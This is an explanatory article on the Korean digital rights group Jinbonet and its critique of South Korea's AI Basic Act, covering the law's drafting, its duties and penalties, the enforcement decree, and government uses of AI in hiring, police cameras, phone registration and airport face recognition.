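# Jinbonet (now the Digital Justice Network) and its critique of South Korea's AI Basic Act

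## The organisation, its allies and the making of the AI Basic Act

Jinbonet (진보네트워크센터, the Korean Progressive Network Center) is a digital rights organisation in Seoul. Activists founded it in 1998 to run internet services for social movements, and it has campaigned on privacy, surveillance and free expression ever since. It is now called the Digital Justice Network (디지털정의네트워크), though most of the documents in the dispute described below use the older name.

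That dispute concerns South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 and that took effect on 22 January 2026. Some English sources call it the AI Framework Act. It supports the AI industry and imposes duties on companies, including special duties for "high-impact AI", meaning systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Jinbonet and its allies wanted a law on AI, but they say this one does too little to control the risks and leaves people assessed by AI systems with hardly any way to contest the result.

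### From a strike to a policy group

Jinbonet grew out of a general strike in 1997. Oh Byoung-il, one of its founders, later told the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups that use the internet for social causes, that the strike had shown how computer networks could help a movement organise across borders. At a labour media conference in Seoul the same year, activists drew on similar networks in Japan, the United States and Britain to set up Jinbonet, which they launched in 1998. Oh argued that social movements needed their own infrastructure because the state and media companies had built the country's networks and could easily use them for censorship.

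The group still provides it. APC reported that Jinbonet had supplied web hosting, email, blogs and mailing lists to hundreds of civic groups, trade unions and individuals by its twentieth anniversary. Its second job, advocacy, grew out of the first. In 2007, for example, it fought an amendment that would have made phone companies, credit card firms and transit operators keep customer records for up to a year so that investigators could request them. Oh has worked there full time since the founding and became president in 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile page, *Byoung-il Oh*.

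Jinbonet's funding on record is for single projects. The Daum Foundation, a Korean charity, sponsored a Jinbonet website on information rights, and APC has paid for research reports and a forum on AI legislation. Jinbonet also belongs to the APC network, which publishes many of its English texts. APC is therefore a good source for Jinbonet's views but weak evidence that they are right.

APC lists the Digital Justice Network as "formerly" Jinbonet but gives no date or reason for the change of name. The group was still publishing as Jinbonet on 15 February 2025, so the change presumably came later.

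### The allies, and who speaks for whom

Jinbonet rarely acts alone on AI. Its closest partner is the Institute for Digital Rights, a research body that activists set up in 2015 with Jinbonet's support. Chang Yeo-kyung, who runs the institute, said in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* that it was founded because many activists felt separate campaigns could no longer keep up with a fast-growing and specialised field of policy. Chang also gives Jinbonet part of the credit for the Personal Information Protection Act of 2011. The other regular partners are People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic watchdog, and MINBYUN, an association of progressive lawyers, which takes part through its digital information committee.

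These groups agree on most things, but they make some statements separately and others jointly. Oh's articles for APC give Jinbonet's own views, while the detailed legal opinions are coalition documents. Jinbonet and the institute jointly produced the fullest English account of the law's history, by Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*. Its authors include an official of the teachers' union. Chang's interviews give the institute's view and also describe AI Civil Action, a newer and wider coalition that brought in environmental and women's organisations in late March 2026, after the Act was in force.

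### Three state bodies

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) has the most power over AI. It both promotes the industry and enforces the Act, and the coalition thinks one body should not do both. To promote the industry, it draws up a national AI plan every three years, supports research and standards, and trains specialists. To enforce the Act, it can demand documents from an AI business operator, which is a company or body that develops AI or offers products or services using it. It can also investigate an operator and then order it to stop or correct a violation. Chang and colleagues note that an operator that violates the duties for high-impact AI can be fined only if it disobeys such an order.

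The National Human Rights Commission of Korea issues non-binding recommendations. It published human rights guidelines for AI on 11 May 2022 and a tool for assessing AI's impact on human rights in May 2024. According to APC, Jinbonet activists took part in the research behind both. When the commission and the coalition make the same demand, their positions are therefore not wholly independent.

The Personal Information Protection Commission (the Privacy Commission) enforces data protection law and can punish companies, as it did over the chatbot Lee Luda. Under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which it enforces, people can already refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it. But the article does not cover automatic decisions that public authorities make under the General Act on Public Administration.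 For those, people have to rely on ordinary administrative appeals. The article's wording also refers to fully automated systems, so it may well not cover a process that ends with a human decision.

### What a human rights approach asks for

On 24 May 2021, 120 civic groups published a declaration calling for an AI law. They wanted a national system of supervision, transparency and public participation, assessment and control of risks, and a means of redress. These demands were broad. Specific rules came later, most fully in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* ("Civil society opinion on the AI bills"), a 17-page opinion that MINBYUN's digital committee, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet and PSPD (2024) sent out on 31 October 2024. It reviews 11 bills then before the Assembly.

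Most of the bills distinguished between business operators and "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service. The coalition argued that this could leave patients without rights. If a hospital diagnoses them with AI it has bought from a developer, the hospital may count as the user and hold whatever rights the law gives to users. The same could happen to someone whose claim to welfare benefits is assessed by an AI system, or to a suspect whom the police profile with AI, who may never learn that it was used. The coalition therefore wanted the law to recognise affected persons as a separate category and give them rights whether or not they use the system themselves.

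Most of the other demands follow from this. An affected person needs to know that AI was used, to get an explanation, to object, and to complain to an authority that can act. All of this depends on records, so the coalition asked for separate duties for developers and for the organisations that use their systems. Developers would have to document their systems, keep logs, check their training data and give proper information to those organisations. The organisations would have to follow the instructions, monitor the system, report accidents and inform the people it affects. They would also have to assess the impact on human rights before harm occurs, which the Human Rights Commission had also recommended. Only one of the 11 bills, by the lawmaker Lee Hoon-ki, mentioned impact assessment, and under it operators would merely have had to make an effort to carry one out.

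The coalition also wanted the law to ban some uses of AI. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits social credit scoring, face databases built by scraping the internet and, with exceptions, real-time face recognition at a distance. According to Chang and colleagues, the government replied that no country outside the EU had such bans and that they could hold back industry. The four groups answered that a company resists a ban much harder once it has built the product, and that letting firms develop something the law will later forbid doesn't help industry. The second argument is persuasive only if a ban is coming anyway, which the government doubted.

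Finally, all 11 bills put the Ministry of Science and ICT in charge of supervision. The coalition asked for an independent body instead, arguing that the ministry favoured industry and had shown little interest or expertise in safety and human rights.

In the opinion, the groups asked for targeted regulation rather than as much as possible. They thought the definition of AI in most of the bills was too broad, since it would have covered old-fashioned translation software. They objected to the term "high-risk area AI" because not every system in a risky field is itself risky. They supported a state AI safety institute. They also accepted that penalties make little sense until the duties behind them are specific, so they wanted more time for debate.

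Their account of the existing situation is less careful. The opinion describes AI that threatens safety and human rights entering the country "without any regulation", but the law firm Hwawoo counted 23 statutes and regulations that already governed AI in practice in *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024), a newsletter on AI compliance from the same month. The coalition's claim that no law spelled out what a provider or operator of AI had to do was better supported. Its examples of harm also vary in how well they support its proposals. The case of a robot that crushed a worker in November 2023 after misidentifying him as a box clearly supports requiring records and accident reports. The dismissal of 240 call-centre staff at KB Kookmin Bank after it introduced an AI service is a real grievance, but it is hard to see which of the proposed duties would have prevented it.

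### The 2023 bill: "permit first, regulate later"

The government had treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity since its national strategy of December 2019. Several members of the 21st National Assembly (May 2020 to May 2024) proposed AI bills. Industry was involved early, and in August 2021 the software trade group BSA sent comments on one of these bills, by Jung Pil-mo. On 14 February 2023 a legislative subcommittee of the Science and ICT Committee passed a single text merged from several bills.

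The bill was best known for the principle of "permit first, regulate later", under which new AI products could enter the market by default and would be restricted later if problems appeared. According to Oh, the bill did not require providers to control risks, set no penalties and offered no remedy to people who were harmed. Chang and colleagues cite the subcommittee's minutes as evidence that members barely debated the main issues.

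Civil society groups asked the full committee not to take up the bill. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which Chang and colleagues describe as the real force behind the text, replied in writing to the groups' opinion on 26 April 2023, and the groups sent a rebuttal. On 21 August the Human Rights Commission sent the Speaker of the Assembly its own recommendation to delete "permit first, regulate later" and add provisions to prevent rights violations and discrimination, including human rights impact assessments.

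Meanwhile, digital rights groups including Jinbonet had begun writing their own bill. They presented a draft to a wider group of activists and experts on 22 November 2023, at a forum funded by APC. Oh wrote at the time that industry, sympathetic experts and the conservative press argued that Europe was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, and that Korea, which had its own large AI developers such as Naver and Kakao, had no reason to hurry.

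The ministry made one concession, dropping the "permit first" clause, and presented it as proof that it had listened. The coalition replied that the bill still included none of its other demands. According to Chang and colleagues, the ministry told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" civil society's views. The ministry pressed for passage before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term expired at the end of that month.

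### Nineteen bills and a petition

Lawmakers introduced new bills as soon as the 22nd Assembly opened. The most important, introduced by Jung Jeom-sik and signed by every member of the ruling People Power Party, amounted to the government's proposal. It left out the "permit first" clause but otherwise stayed close to the 2023 text. The coalition published its first opinion on 1 July 2024 and asked the Assembly to form a special committee on AI, because the subject reached well beyond science and industry, but the Assembly left the bills with the Science and ICT Committee.

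That committee held a public hearing on 24 September. Choi Kyung-jin, a professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, called for special exceptions to speed up innovation, as reported in Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*. Other experts stressed regulation. According to the coalition's summary, the ministry argued that Korea was still at an early stage of adopting AI and should keep regulation to a minimum, and that penalties needed a social consensus first. After two subcommittee meetings, the committee approved a text that merged 19 bills. The merged text newly exempted defence and national security systems, a change Chang and colleagues attribute to a request from the National Intelligence Service.

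The coalition's alternative never became a bill. The groups submitted it as a petition on 3 December 2024 through Kim Nam-geun, a member of the opposition Democratic Party, intending it as a basis for later amendments. That day President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, which he soon had to lift, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. During this crisis, the parties agreed to pass a package of laws "for people's livelihood". The package included the AI Basic Act, which passed on 26 December without dispute between the parties.

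Jinbonet and its allies describe these two years as a process that shut them out. Oh, writing for APC, said that no lawmakers had fought to protect citizens from AI's risks, and Chang says the ministry excluded civil society and that the Human Rights Commission's views were not reflected at all. But their own documents show that the coalition was at least partly heard. The October opinion praises individual lawmakers: Kwon Chil-seung for proposing bans, Hwang Hee for a list of users' rights, and Kim Woo-young for separating those who provide AI from those who operate it. Chang and colleagues also list real changes from the government's bill. The final Act defines affected persons, allows them to file complaints, states as a basic principle that they should receive an explanation where technically and reasonably possible, and gives the ministry its power to investigate. Of the Human Rights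 Commission's two plainest requests in 2023, one was met, with the removal of the "permit first" clause, and the other was met weakly, since operators of high-impact AI must "make efforts" to assess its impact. The outcome does not show whether the commission, the coalition or sympathetic lawmakers brought about these changes.

The complaint that industry came first has support from outside the coalition. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a state research institute's article on the Act and social security, finds that the Act combines the European model, based on basic rights, with the American model, based on industry, and leans towards the American one. By contrast, Kim and Omar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the American think tank ITIF, praise the Act's support for industry but object to its regulation, which they think gives companies more paperwork without making them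 more accountable.

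## What the text of the law leaves out, and the replies

Both sides are arguing about a small part of the Act. Most of its 43 articles set up institutions or support industry, and the duties on companies are mainly in Articles 31 to 36. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) translates and criticises the most important of these provisions. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, sits on a division of the presidential AI council and receives ministry research funding, but attacks the ministry's handling of the Act. Park is not an ally of Jinbonet either, having advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU.

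### Duties and penalties

Under Article 31, an operator that offers a product or service using high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. It must also label what generative AI produces, and make clear to users when realistic sound, images or video are artificial. Article 32 covers systems trained with very large amounts of computation. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry.

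For high-impact AI there are further rules. The operator has to check in advance whether its system belongs in the category, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If the system does belong there, Article 34 requires the operator to:

- run a risk management plan
- plan how to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data, as far as is technically feasible
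- run a plan to protect users
- assign people to oversee the system
- keep documents showing that it has done all this

The ministry publishes the details of these measures, but the Act only lets it "recommend" that operators follow them.

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate and order corrections, and under Article 43 it can impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, a legal guide, lists three grounds for a fine: disobeying an order, failing to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a representative in Korea, which large foreign operators must do. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds refusing an inspection. The EU can fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* by the IAPP, an association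 of privacy professionals.

### Seven objections

Chang and colleagues set out seven objections soon after the Act passed. One, which nobody disputes, is that the Act prohibits no use of AI. The EU's law has four levels of risk, with prohibited uses at the top, whereas most of the Korean duties apply only to high-impact AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025). The ministry argues that the EU is alone in prohibiting uses of AI, and Park's account of a worldwide turn to lighter regulation gives this some support. One of Park's examples is the EU's own proposal of November 2025 to delay its rules on high-risk AI. But the resulting amendment, which delayed those rules, also banned apps that create fake nude images, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

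The coalition also finds the list of high-impact uses too narrow. The English text in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, has ten fields:

- energy
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear safety
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments such as hiring and loan decisions
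- transport
- decisions by public bodies
- the assessment of school pupils

Chang and colleagues think it unclear whether this covers biometric analysis for other purposes, emotion recognition, court decisions, elections, communications networks or product safety. They are right that the list doesn't mention elections or communications networks. But two of the items are quite open-ended. One covers any judgment or evaluation with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, with hiring and loans only as examples, so emotion recognition in a job interview could well fall under it. The other, the eleventh, lets the government add fields by decree, so it could close most of these gaps without going back to the Assembly.

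The objection that companies are fined only after ignoring an order is correct for Article 34, but not for every duty connected with high-impact AI. A company that fails to notify users can be fined immediately. Park cites a press release from the day the Act took effect, in which the ministry described its approach as "minimum necessary regulation".

The complaint about affected persons is the most serious of the seven, and the text of the law mostly supports it. Park reviewed each duty and found that only the impact assessment protects affected persons. Notices, labels and protection plans are all for users. Article 3 includes the principle that affected persons should receive an explanation, but this is hard to rely on because it doesn't specify who must explain a decision or by when.

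Training data is a smaller issue. The coalition wants disclosure from the makers of general-purpose models, but Article 32 does not require it, and Article 34 requires an outline of training data only for high-impact AI.

The duty in Article 35 to "make efforts" on impact assessment is as weak as the coalition says. Park confirms that an operator that makes no effort risks neither an order nor a fine. Operators do have a commercial incentive, since state bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. According to Park, a separate law on AI in public administration, the subject of MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use*, will require public bodies that use AI to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027. The coalition's objection will then apply mainly to private companies.

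The last objection concerns the exemption for defence and national security systems. The government and the Assembly say that separate legislation should deal with these systems. Chang and colleagues reply that nobody knows when such laws will come, and that the Act could have covered the systems in the meantime and left room for special rules. Their reply seems reasonable, especially since the intelligence service that would benefit from the exemption requested it.

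Chang and colleagues also acknowledge improvements on the government's bill. Besides the complaint procedure and the powers of investigation, they welcome the use of the OECD's definition of an AI system, the addition of pupil assessment to the high-impact list and the stronger labelling rules for deepfakes. Park credits the coalition with more influence than it claims for itself. Ministry officials implied to Park that they had included regulation at all because they could not otherwise win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers.

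### A rejected job applicant

Park uses hiring to show how the duties work. A developer builds a hiring system, a reseller sells it to an employer, and the employer uses it to turn down an applicant.

| | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with full duties | Operator, with high-impact duties |
| Reseller | Distributor, with light duties | Operator, with high-impact duties |
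| Employer | Deployer, with duties of its own | User, whom the Act protects |
| Applicant | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Affected person, with almost no protection |

The notice under Article 31 therefore goes to the employer, who bought the system and presumably already knows that it uses AI. The plans for explanation and protection are also for the employer. The employer has no obligations to the applicant under the Act. The applicant can report the developer or the reseller to the ministry, which may investigate, order a correction, and fine the company if it disobeys, but none of these steps requires the employer to reconsider the application.

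Even that assumes the system counts as high-impact. The ministry's guideline of 22 January 2026 covers hiring only when it is fully automated, so if a recruiter makes the final decision, Article 34 probably binds nobody. Data protection law also gives applicants a right against the employer to refuse an automated decision or have it explained, in force since 15 March 2024 according to Hwawoo. But that right too depends on full automation. If a program scores an applicant and a recruiter then rejects them, the applicant may well fall outside both laws.

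Hospital patients are in the same position, as the coalition warned in 2024. In a January 2026 interview on the rights of affected persons, Chang Yeo-kyung said the Act's biggest problem was that it let hospitals and companies off as "users". Park agrees, and the American technology companies agree in part. Their trade association, CCIA (2025), asked the ministry to separate the duties of AI developers from those of companies that build AI into their services, and to keep the word "user" for whoever finally receives the product. But the three want different things from the change. The coalition wants firm duties on hospitals and employers, while Park would make them disclose their use of AI but suggests limiting compulsory impact assessments to public bodies at first, to spare industry the cost.

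The Act's wording does not fully settle who is a user. It defines one kind of operator as a business that provides AI products or services "by use of" a developer's AI. Park argues that this phrase describes businesses like the employer better than it describes resellers, and points out that the guideline does not bind the courts. But an employer that screens applicants is hardly providing them with an AI service, so the ministry's reading is plausible. Under that reading, someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora is also a user, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains, and so has no duty under the Act to label it.

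In its guideline on operators' duties, the ministry does ask companies to consider affected persons when the user is someone else. Park finds no basis for this in the statute. The request is a recommendation that the applicant could not enforce.

### The enforcement decree

The Ministry of Science and ICT released a first draft of the enforcement decree in September 2025 and the formal draft on 12 November, with comments open until 22 December, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Under the draft, the ministry would decide whether a system was high-impact by weighing the field of use, the severity of the risk and the possible harm to basic rights. Operators would get an answer within 30 days, Asia Business Daily reported, and would have to publish their main safety measures, apart from trade secrets.

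The Human Rights Commission responded on 21 December with eight recommendations. It wanted the decree to spell out the high-impact fields and include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which the EU prohibits. It asked for protection for job applicants, patients and borrowers as affected persons. The draft let the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the police decide which systems were exempt on security grounds, and the commission wanted the presidential AI council to review those decisions. It also proposed:

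- lowering the threshold for large systems from 10²⁶ computing operations to 10²⁵
- keeping documents for ten years instead of five
- turning a duty to "make efforts" to cooperate into a duty to cooperate
- repeating impact assessments before major changes to a system
- giving human rights experts seats on the council

Fifteen organisations, among them the Digital Justice Network, trade unions and consumer groups, backed all eight on 29 December in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. They said the draft relaxed the responsibilities of the state and industry even further than the Act did. They also complained that the ministry had held an explanatory session two days after comments closed. They inferred that the session was meant to hear from industry, but admitted they did not know what was discussed.

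Companies were also unhappy. BSA, the software trade group, told the ministry in October that industry feared the duties would hamper innovation and discourage investment. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) called for tests of how systems perform instead of "box-ticking paperwork", and objected to rules that single out foreign firms by revenue and number of users. Investigations under Article 40 particularly alarmed companies. The ministry offered to write exceptions into the decree, but companies thought the criteria were too vague, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. The Human Rights Commission wanted the exceptions deleted because the Act had not authorised the ministry to create any.

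The government issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also required that a system use state-of-the-art technology and have the potential for a broad and serious impact. Park reports that no Korean model reaches the threshold and that probably only a few American ones do. Digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships are exempt from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with the laws of their own sectors. The guideline narrowed the high-impact category further, mostly to systems that work without human intervention. The ministry said that, apart from highly automated self-driving cars, few current uses of AI qualify.

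This makes it hard to accept that the high-impact rules are already a heavy burden on industry as a whole. It also strengthens the coalition's objection to the narrow list, which had rested on the Act alone. Industry has a better case over resellers, many of which are start-ups. After excusing employers and hospitals, the ministry gave resellers some of the duties that would naturally fall to those users, including an impact assessment for people the resellers will never meet. The decree reduces this burden somewhat. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a business that uses a developer's system without substantially changing it can rely on measures the developer has already taken.

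### Delay, grace and amendment

Some lawmakers wanted to delay enforcement of the Act. In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the Science and ICT Committee, introduced a bill to postpone it for three years. In July the ministry denied that it had decided on a delay, and in September the Human Rights Commission urged caution about delaying. The bill failed to win support in the committee.

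The ministry chose a grace period instead. Cooley mentions one year without fines, while Shin & Kim describe a period of at least a year that also suspends investigations and the corrective orders that must come before a fine. Park adds that the ministry will still investigate serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

The Assembly has already amended the Act once, on 30 December 2025. Some of the changes took effect with the Act in January, and the rest were due on 21 July 2026. They deal mainly with the presidential council, support for specialists and the use of AI in the public sector. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles for the amended Act (KLRI, 2026) has new headings on help with the cost of using AI and on research institutes, but none on the rights of affected persons.

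In May 2026 the ministry proposed a draft decree for these changes that would count job seekers among the "AI-vulnerable", along with farmers and women returning to work, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The ministry included them because they have less access to expensive AI services, not because employers use AI to judge them. Their inclusion might still help the rejected applicant a little, because Article 35 requires any impact assessment to take account of vulnerable groups, though an operator that skips the assessment also avoids this requirement.

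A more important change, still under discussion, would make the Act protect the "affected person" instead of the "user" and divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the organisations that use their systems. The presidential AI council's action plan, final since 25 February 2026, instructs the ministry to amend the Act in this way. The coalition has wanted something close to this since 2024, though the council also wants lighter duties for industry. Park, whose draft served as a model for this part of the plan, reports that the ministry has set up a task force but questions how much of the change will reach the final bill. The day after the Act took effect, the four groups called for work on correcting it, and the wider AI Civil Action coalition formed two months later.

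Until such a bill passes, the gap in the hiring example will remain, however strictly the ministry enforces the rest of the Act. The text does not determine how strict that enforcement will be, and the ministry has wide discretion over whom to investigate. It has not yet shown whether it would treat a discriminatory hiring system as a human rights case serious enough to pursue during the grace period. Routine fines cannot begin before late January 2027.

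## What official records show about government AI: hiring, police cameras and airport face recognition

Nobody has a complete list of the AI systems that Korean public bodies use. Chang and colleagues found that, as of late 2024, public institutions did not have to register their systems, and neither the Ministry of Science and ICT nor the interior ministry had fully surveyed them. The nearest thing to a list is a count by the Software Policy & Research Institute, which found 3,870 AI contracts on the state procurement website from 2013 to 2022, and AI systems at 238 of the 420 institutions it studied. The institute did not sort the contracts by risk, so a town hall chatbot counts the same as a system that looks for welfare voucher fraud.

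The interior ministry published a draft guide to buying AI in April 2021. It asked officials to review the ethics of a project beforehand and watch for malfunctions afterwards. The ministry had still not adopted the guide by the end of 2024, and told Chang and colleagues that it was preparing a broader strategy first. Other guidelines followed in April 2024, but they covered only "advanced" AI. Outsiders have therefore had to rely on disclosure requests, documents released to lawmakers and government plans.

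### Hiring

Chang and colleagues write that public institutions introduced AI recruitment systems without properly assessing their risks and performance, but the summary of their report names no institution and gives no test results. APC's *Controversial Cases on AI in Republic of Korea*, which summarises research that APC helped to fund, also lists recruitment AI among the country's disputed systems because it is opaque and may discriminate. It notes that Korea forbids discrimination on grounds such as gender, disability and age but has no comprehensive anti-discrimination law, so it is unclear what standard would apply to a biased hiring system.

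Chang Yeo-kyung gave a more specific example in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*. A system may give an applicant a "level 2 rating", and the employer may act on it even though neither of them knows how the system produced it. Chang did not name the employer or say whether it was public. The Institute for Digital Rights wants to take up the issue together with people such systems have harmed.

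The Privacy Commission also said in May 2024 that it would publish guidelines for state and private employers by 7 June, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to set up guidelines for responsible AI use in hiring* (2024). The guidelines were to spell out the employer's responsibility to give an adequate explanation to applicants who fell short of the AI's criteria. But an employer that doesn't know what "level 2" means can tell applicants little more than the number.

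To test the claim about public institutions, one would need records of the checks they asked for before buying a system and of their rejection rates for different groups of applicants. Without those records, the coalition has a plausible complaint about opacity but no proof of discrimination.

### Police cameras

The evidence on police cameras is better because the police publish five-year technology plans. In November 2017 the National Police Agency and the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a project to develop "intelligent CCTV" for finding missing children and suspects. Chang and colleagues describe a system that identifies people from a distance in real time by their faces and behaviour, then tracks them.

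The project's budget of 32.5 billion won (over $20 million) was divided among recognition software under the science ministry, wearable devices for checking identity under the industry ministry, and police infrastructure. The police finished a trial at the control centre in Anyang, a city south of Seoul, in November 2023. Their 2024 plan added 750 million won to improve the technology and connect it to the national police system so that it could be used across the country. That is a small sum for a nationwide system, which suggests that the expansion was still at an early stage.

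Besides cameras, the plan for 2024 to 2028 includes a "real-time crime centre" that would combine police data with data from other agencies and predict where crimes may occur. The police also want software that estimates how dangerous individual stalkers and sex offenders are. By 2024 their data platform linked 297 types of data, 172 of them from outside the police.

The police have some internal controls. They assess the human rights impact of their yearly plans, report to the Human Rights Commission and need a resolution from the National Police Commission. They say they will use the data only for limited purposes such as public safety and crime prevention, but these seem to cover most police work. Chang and colleagues object that no independent body reviews the data or the algorithms, and that the police release no information about either. They also say the police hardly publicise their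 hearings.

Their strongest objection is legal. These projects are based on Article 33 of the act on the organisation of the police, which covers research and development. It can justify building a prototype, but Chang and colleagues could not establish what law would allow the police to routinely search the faces of everyone on a street.

On 25 January 2023, the Human Rights Commission recommended that the prime minister halt real-time remote face recognition in public institutions and public places until the Assembly had passed a law to control the risks, according to Cho's news report *Human Rights Commission*. It also wanted an independent body with human rights expertise to assess any such system before the state developed or used it. The commission worried that people who thought they were being watched would stay away from lawful protests. The Anyang trial finished ten months later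 despite the recommendation.

Chang and colleagues overstate international norms when they say that these prohibit the police from using such systems. The UN human rights chief asked in 2021 for a moratorium on face recognition that lacks legal controls. The EU's ban applies only in the EU and has exceptions, including searches for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes, the two groups that the Korean project was meant to find. But police in the EU need a national law that permits the search and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Korean plans, as Chang and colleagues describe them, have neither safeguard. The AI Basic Act would not add them either. Its high-impact list includes biometric analysis for criminal investigations, but high-impact systems don't need a court's approval.

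Existing law has stopped at least one surveillance project. In 2019 Seoul planned to use "robot investigators" to collect tens of thousands of social media posts and check them for signs of crime, but dropped the plan after the Privacy Commission found that it had no legal basis. In 2021 Bucheon, a city west of Seoul, developed a system to follow people with COVID-19 and their contacts across all the city's public cameras. It suspended the project under public pressure after foreign media reported on it. APC's summary mentions both cases.

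### Face checks for mobile phones

Police cameras use one-to-many matching, which searches for a face among many stored ones. The Ministry of Science and ICT has promoted simpler one-to-one matching for people who open mobile phone accounts. The operator activates a number only after the customer's face matches the photograph on their identity card. The ministry wants to stop criminals from registering phones under false names and using them for voice phishing, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea to mandate face biometrics for new mobile numbers by 2026*. *Korea begins trial of mandatory face recognition for new mobile numbers* reports that a trial began on 23 December 2025 in the three big operators' shops and 64 remote sales channels. The ministry planned to introduce the rule fully on 23 March 2026 and extend it to other documents, such as foreigners' registration cards, later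 that year, Asia Business Daily reported.

People opposed the plan before the trial. Financial News' *Growing Public Concerns Over Introduction of Facial Recognition Authentication* (2025) described complaints that nobody had properly explained how companies would manage the data. Members of the People Power Party, by then in opposition, also protested.

On 26 January 2026 Open Net, a digital rights group, and four other organisations called on the ministry to scrap the rule. Their statement, Open Net's *Ministry of Science and ICT Must Scrap the Illegal and Human Rights-Violating* (2026), argues that consent is not free when people need a phone and can't get one without a face scan. The English version does not name the other four groups, so it does not show Jinbonet's position on the phone rule. But Jinbonet has used one of the same arguments elsewhere. The legal reporter 손 (Son Gyeon-jeong)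 reported that Jinbonet activist Kim Min said in 2022 that people can replace a lost identity card or a leaked password but not their face.

Open Net also says that China introduced a similar rule in 2019 and abandoned it after large leaks and little effect on fraud. That would be a strong argument against the Korean plan, but the English statement gives no source for it. The argument about consent does not depend on China, but it is weaker than it looks because the Assembly could authorise the checks by law. The dispute would then be about whether the checks are proportionate.

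### The airport project

The largest of these cases began in April 2019, when the Ministry of Justice and the Ministry of Science and ICT agreed to develop an "AI identification and tracking system" for Incheon Airport. They hoped to let passengers through immigration without scanning their passports and to spot dangerous behaviour early. The government mentioned the project in a press release that June but did not say where the data would come from or who would build the system.

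These details emerged in October 2021, after the ministries gave documents to Park Joo-min, a Democratic Party lawmaker. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021) reported that the Ministry of Justice had supplied about 120 million facial images of foreigners, 100 million to train AI and the rest to test it. The ministry had also supplied about 57.6 million images of South Koreans.

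These figures are for records, not people. The Korean figure is larger than the country's population, although the images came only from citizens who had signed up for automated immigration gates. Chang and colleagues say the ministry selected the records from 320 million, and that the selected records included passport numbers, nationality, birth year and gender. Twelve companies used them to train their software in a laboratory the government had set up. The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* puts the number of companies at 24, and neither account explains the difference.

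The ministry was also collecting new footage. In 2020 it installed 88 cameras around the airport's immigration area, and the project was to have about 400 by 2022. After the public learned of the project, the ministry removed the cameras that were collecting footage for it.

### The legal argument

An automated immigration gate uses one-to-one matching to check that the traveller is the person in the passport photograph. The new system was to use one-to-many matching, in which cameras would photograph people as they walked through and software would search the ministry's database to identify them. The Immigration Act lets officials use biometric information "for entry inspections" and "for departure inspections". Chang and colleagues think this allows only one-to-one checks.

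However, the Act does not mention either kind of matching, and recognising arriving passengers from a distance could arguably still be part of an entry inspection. The ministry's position on training is weaker, because the Act clearly describes using a traveller's photograph to inspect that traveller, and using it to improve a company's software is much further from the wording.

The Ministry of Justice, which had consulted a law firm, admitted that it had not asked for consent but said it did not need to. The Personal Information Protection Act allows an organisation to use data in ways reasonably related to its original reason for collecting it, and the ministry argued that better identity checks were such a use. According to 한국법률일보, a legal newspaper, both ministries also said that the companies were contractors processing data on the ministry's behalf, which does not require consent.

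Jinbonet and its allies replied that the companies were not acting as contractors, because they were also working for themselves. Chang Yeo-kyung told a press conference that more than ten companies had used the data to improve their own products and that many had obtained patents, 손 reported. The ministry could not say which single company it had hired. According to Chang and colleagues, the government had not signed clear contracts, because it planned to choose the best performers later.

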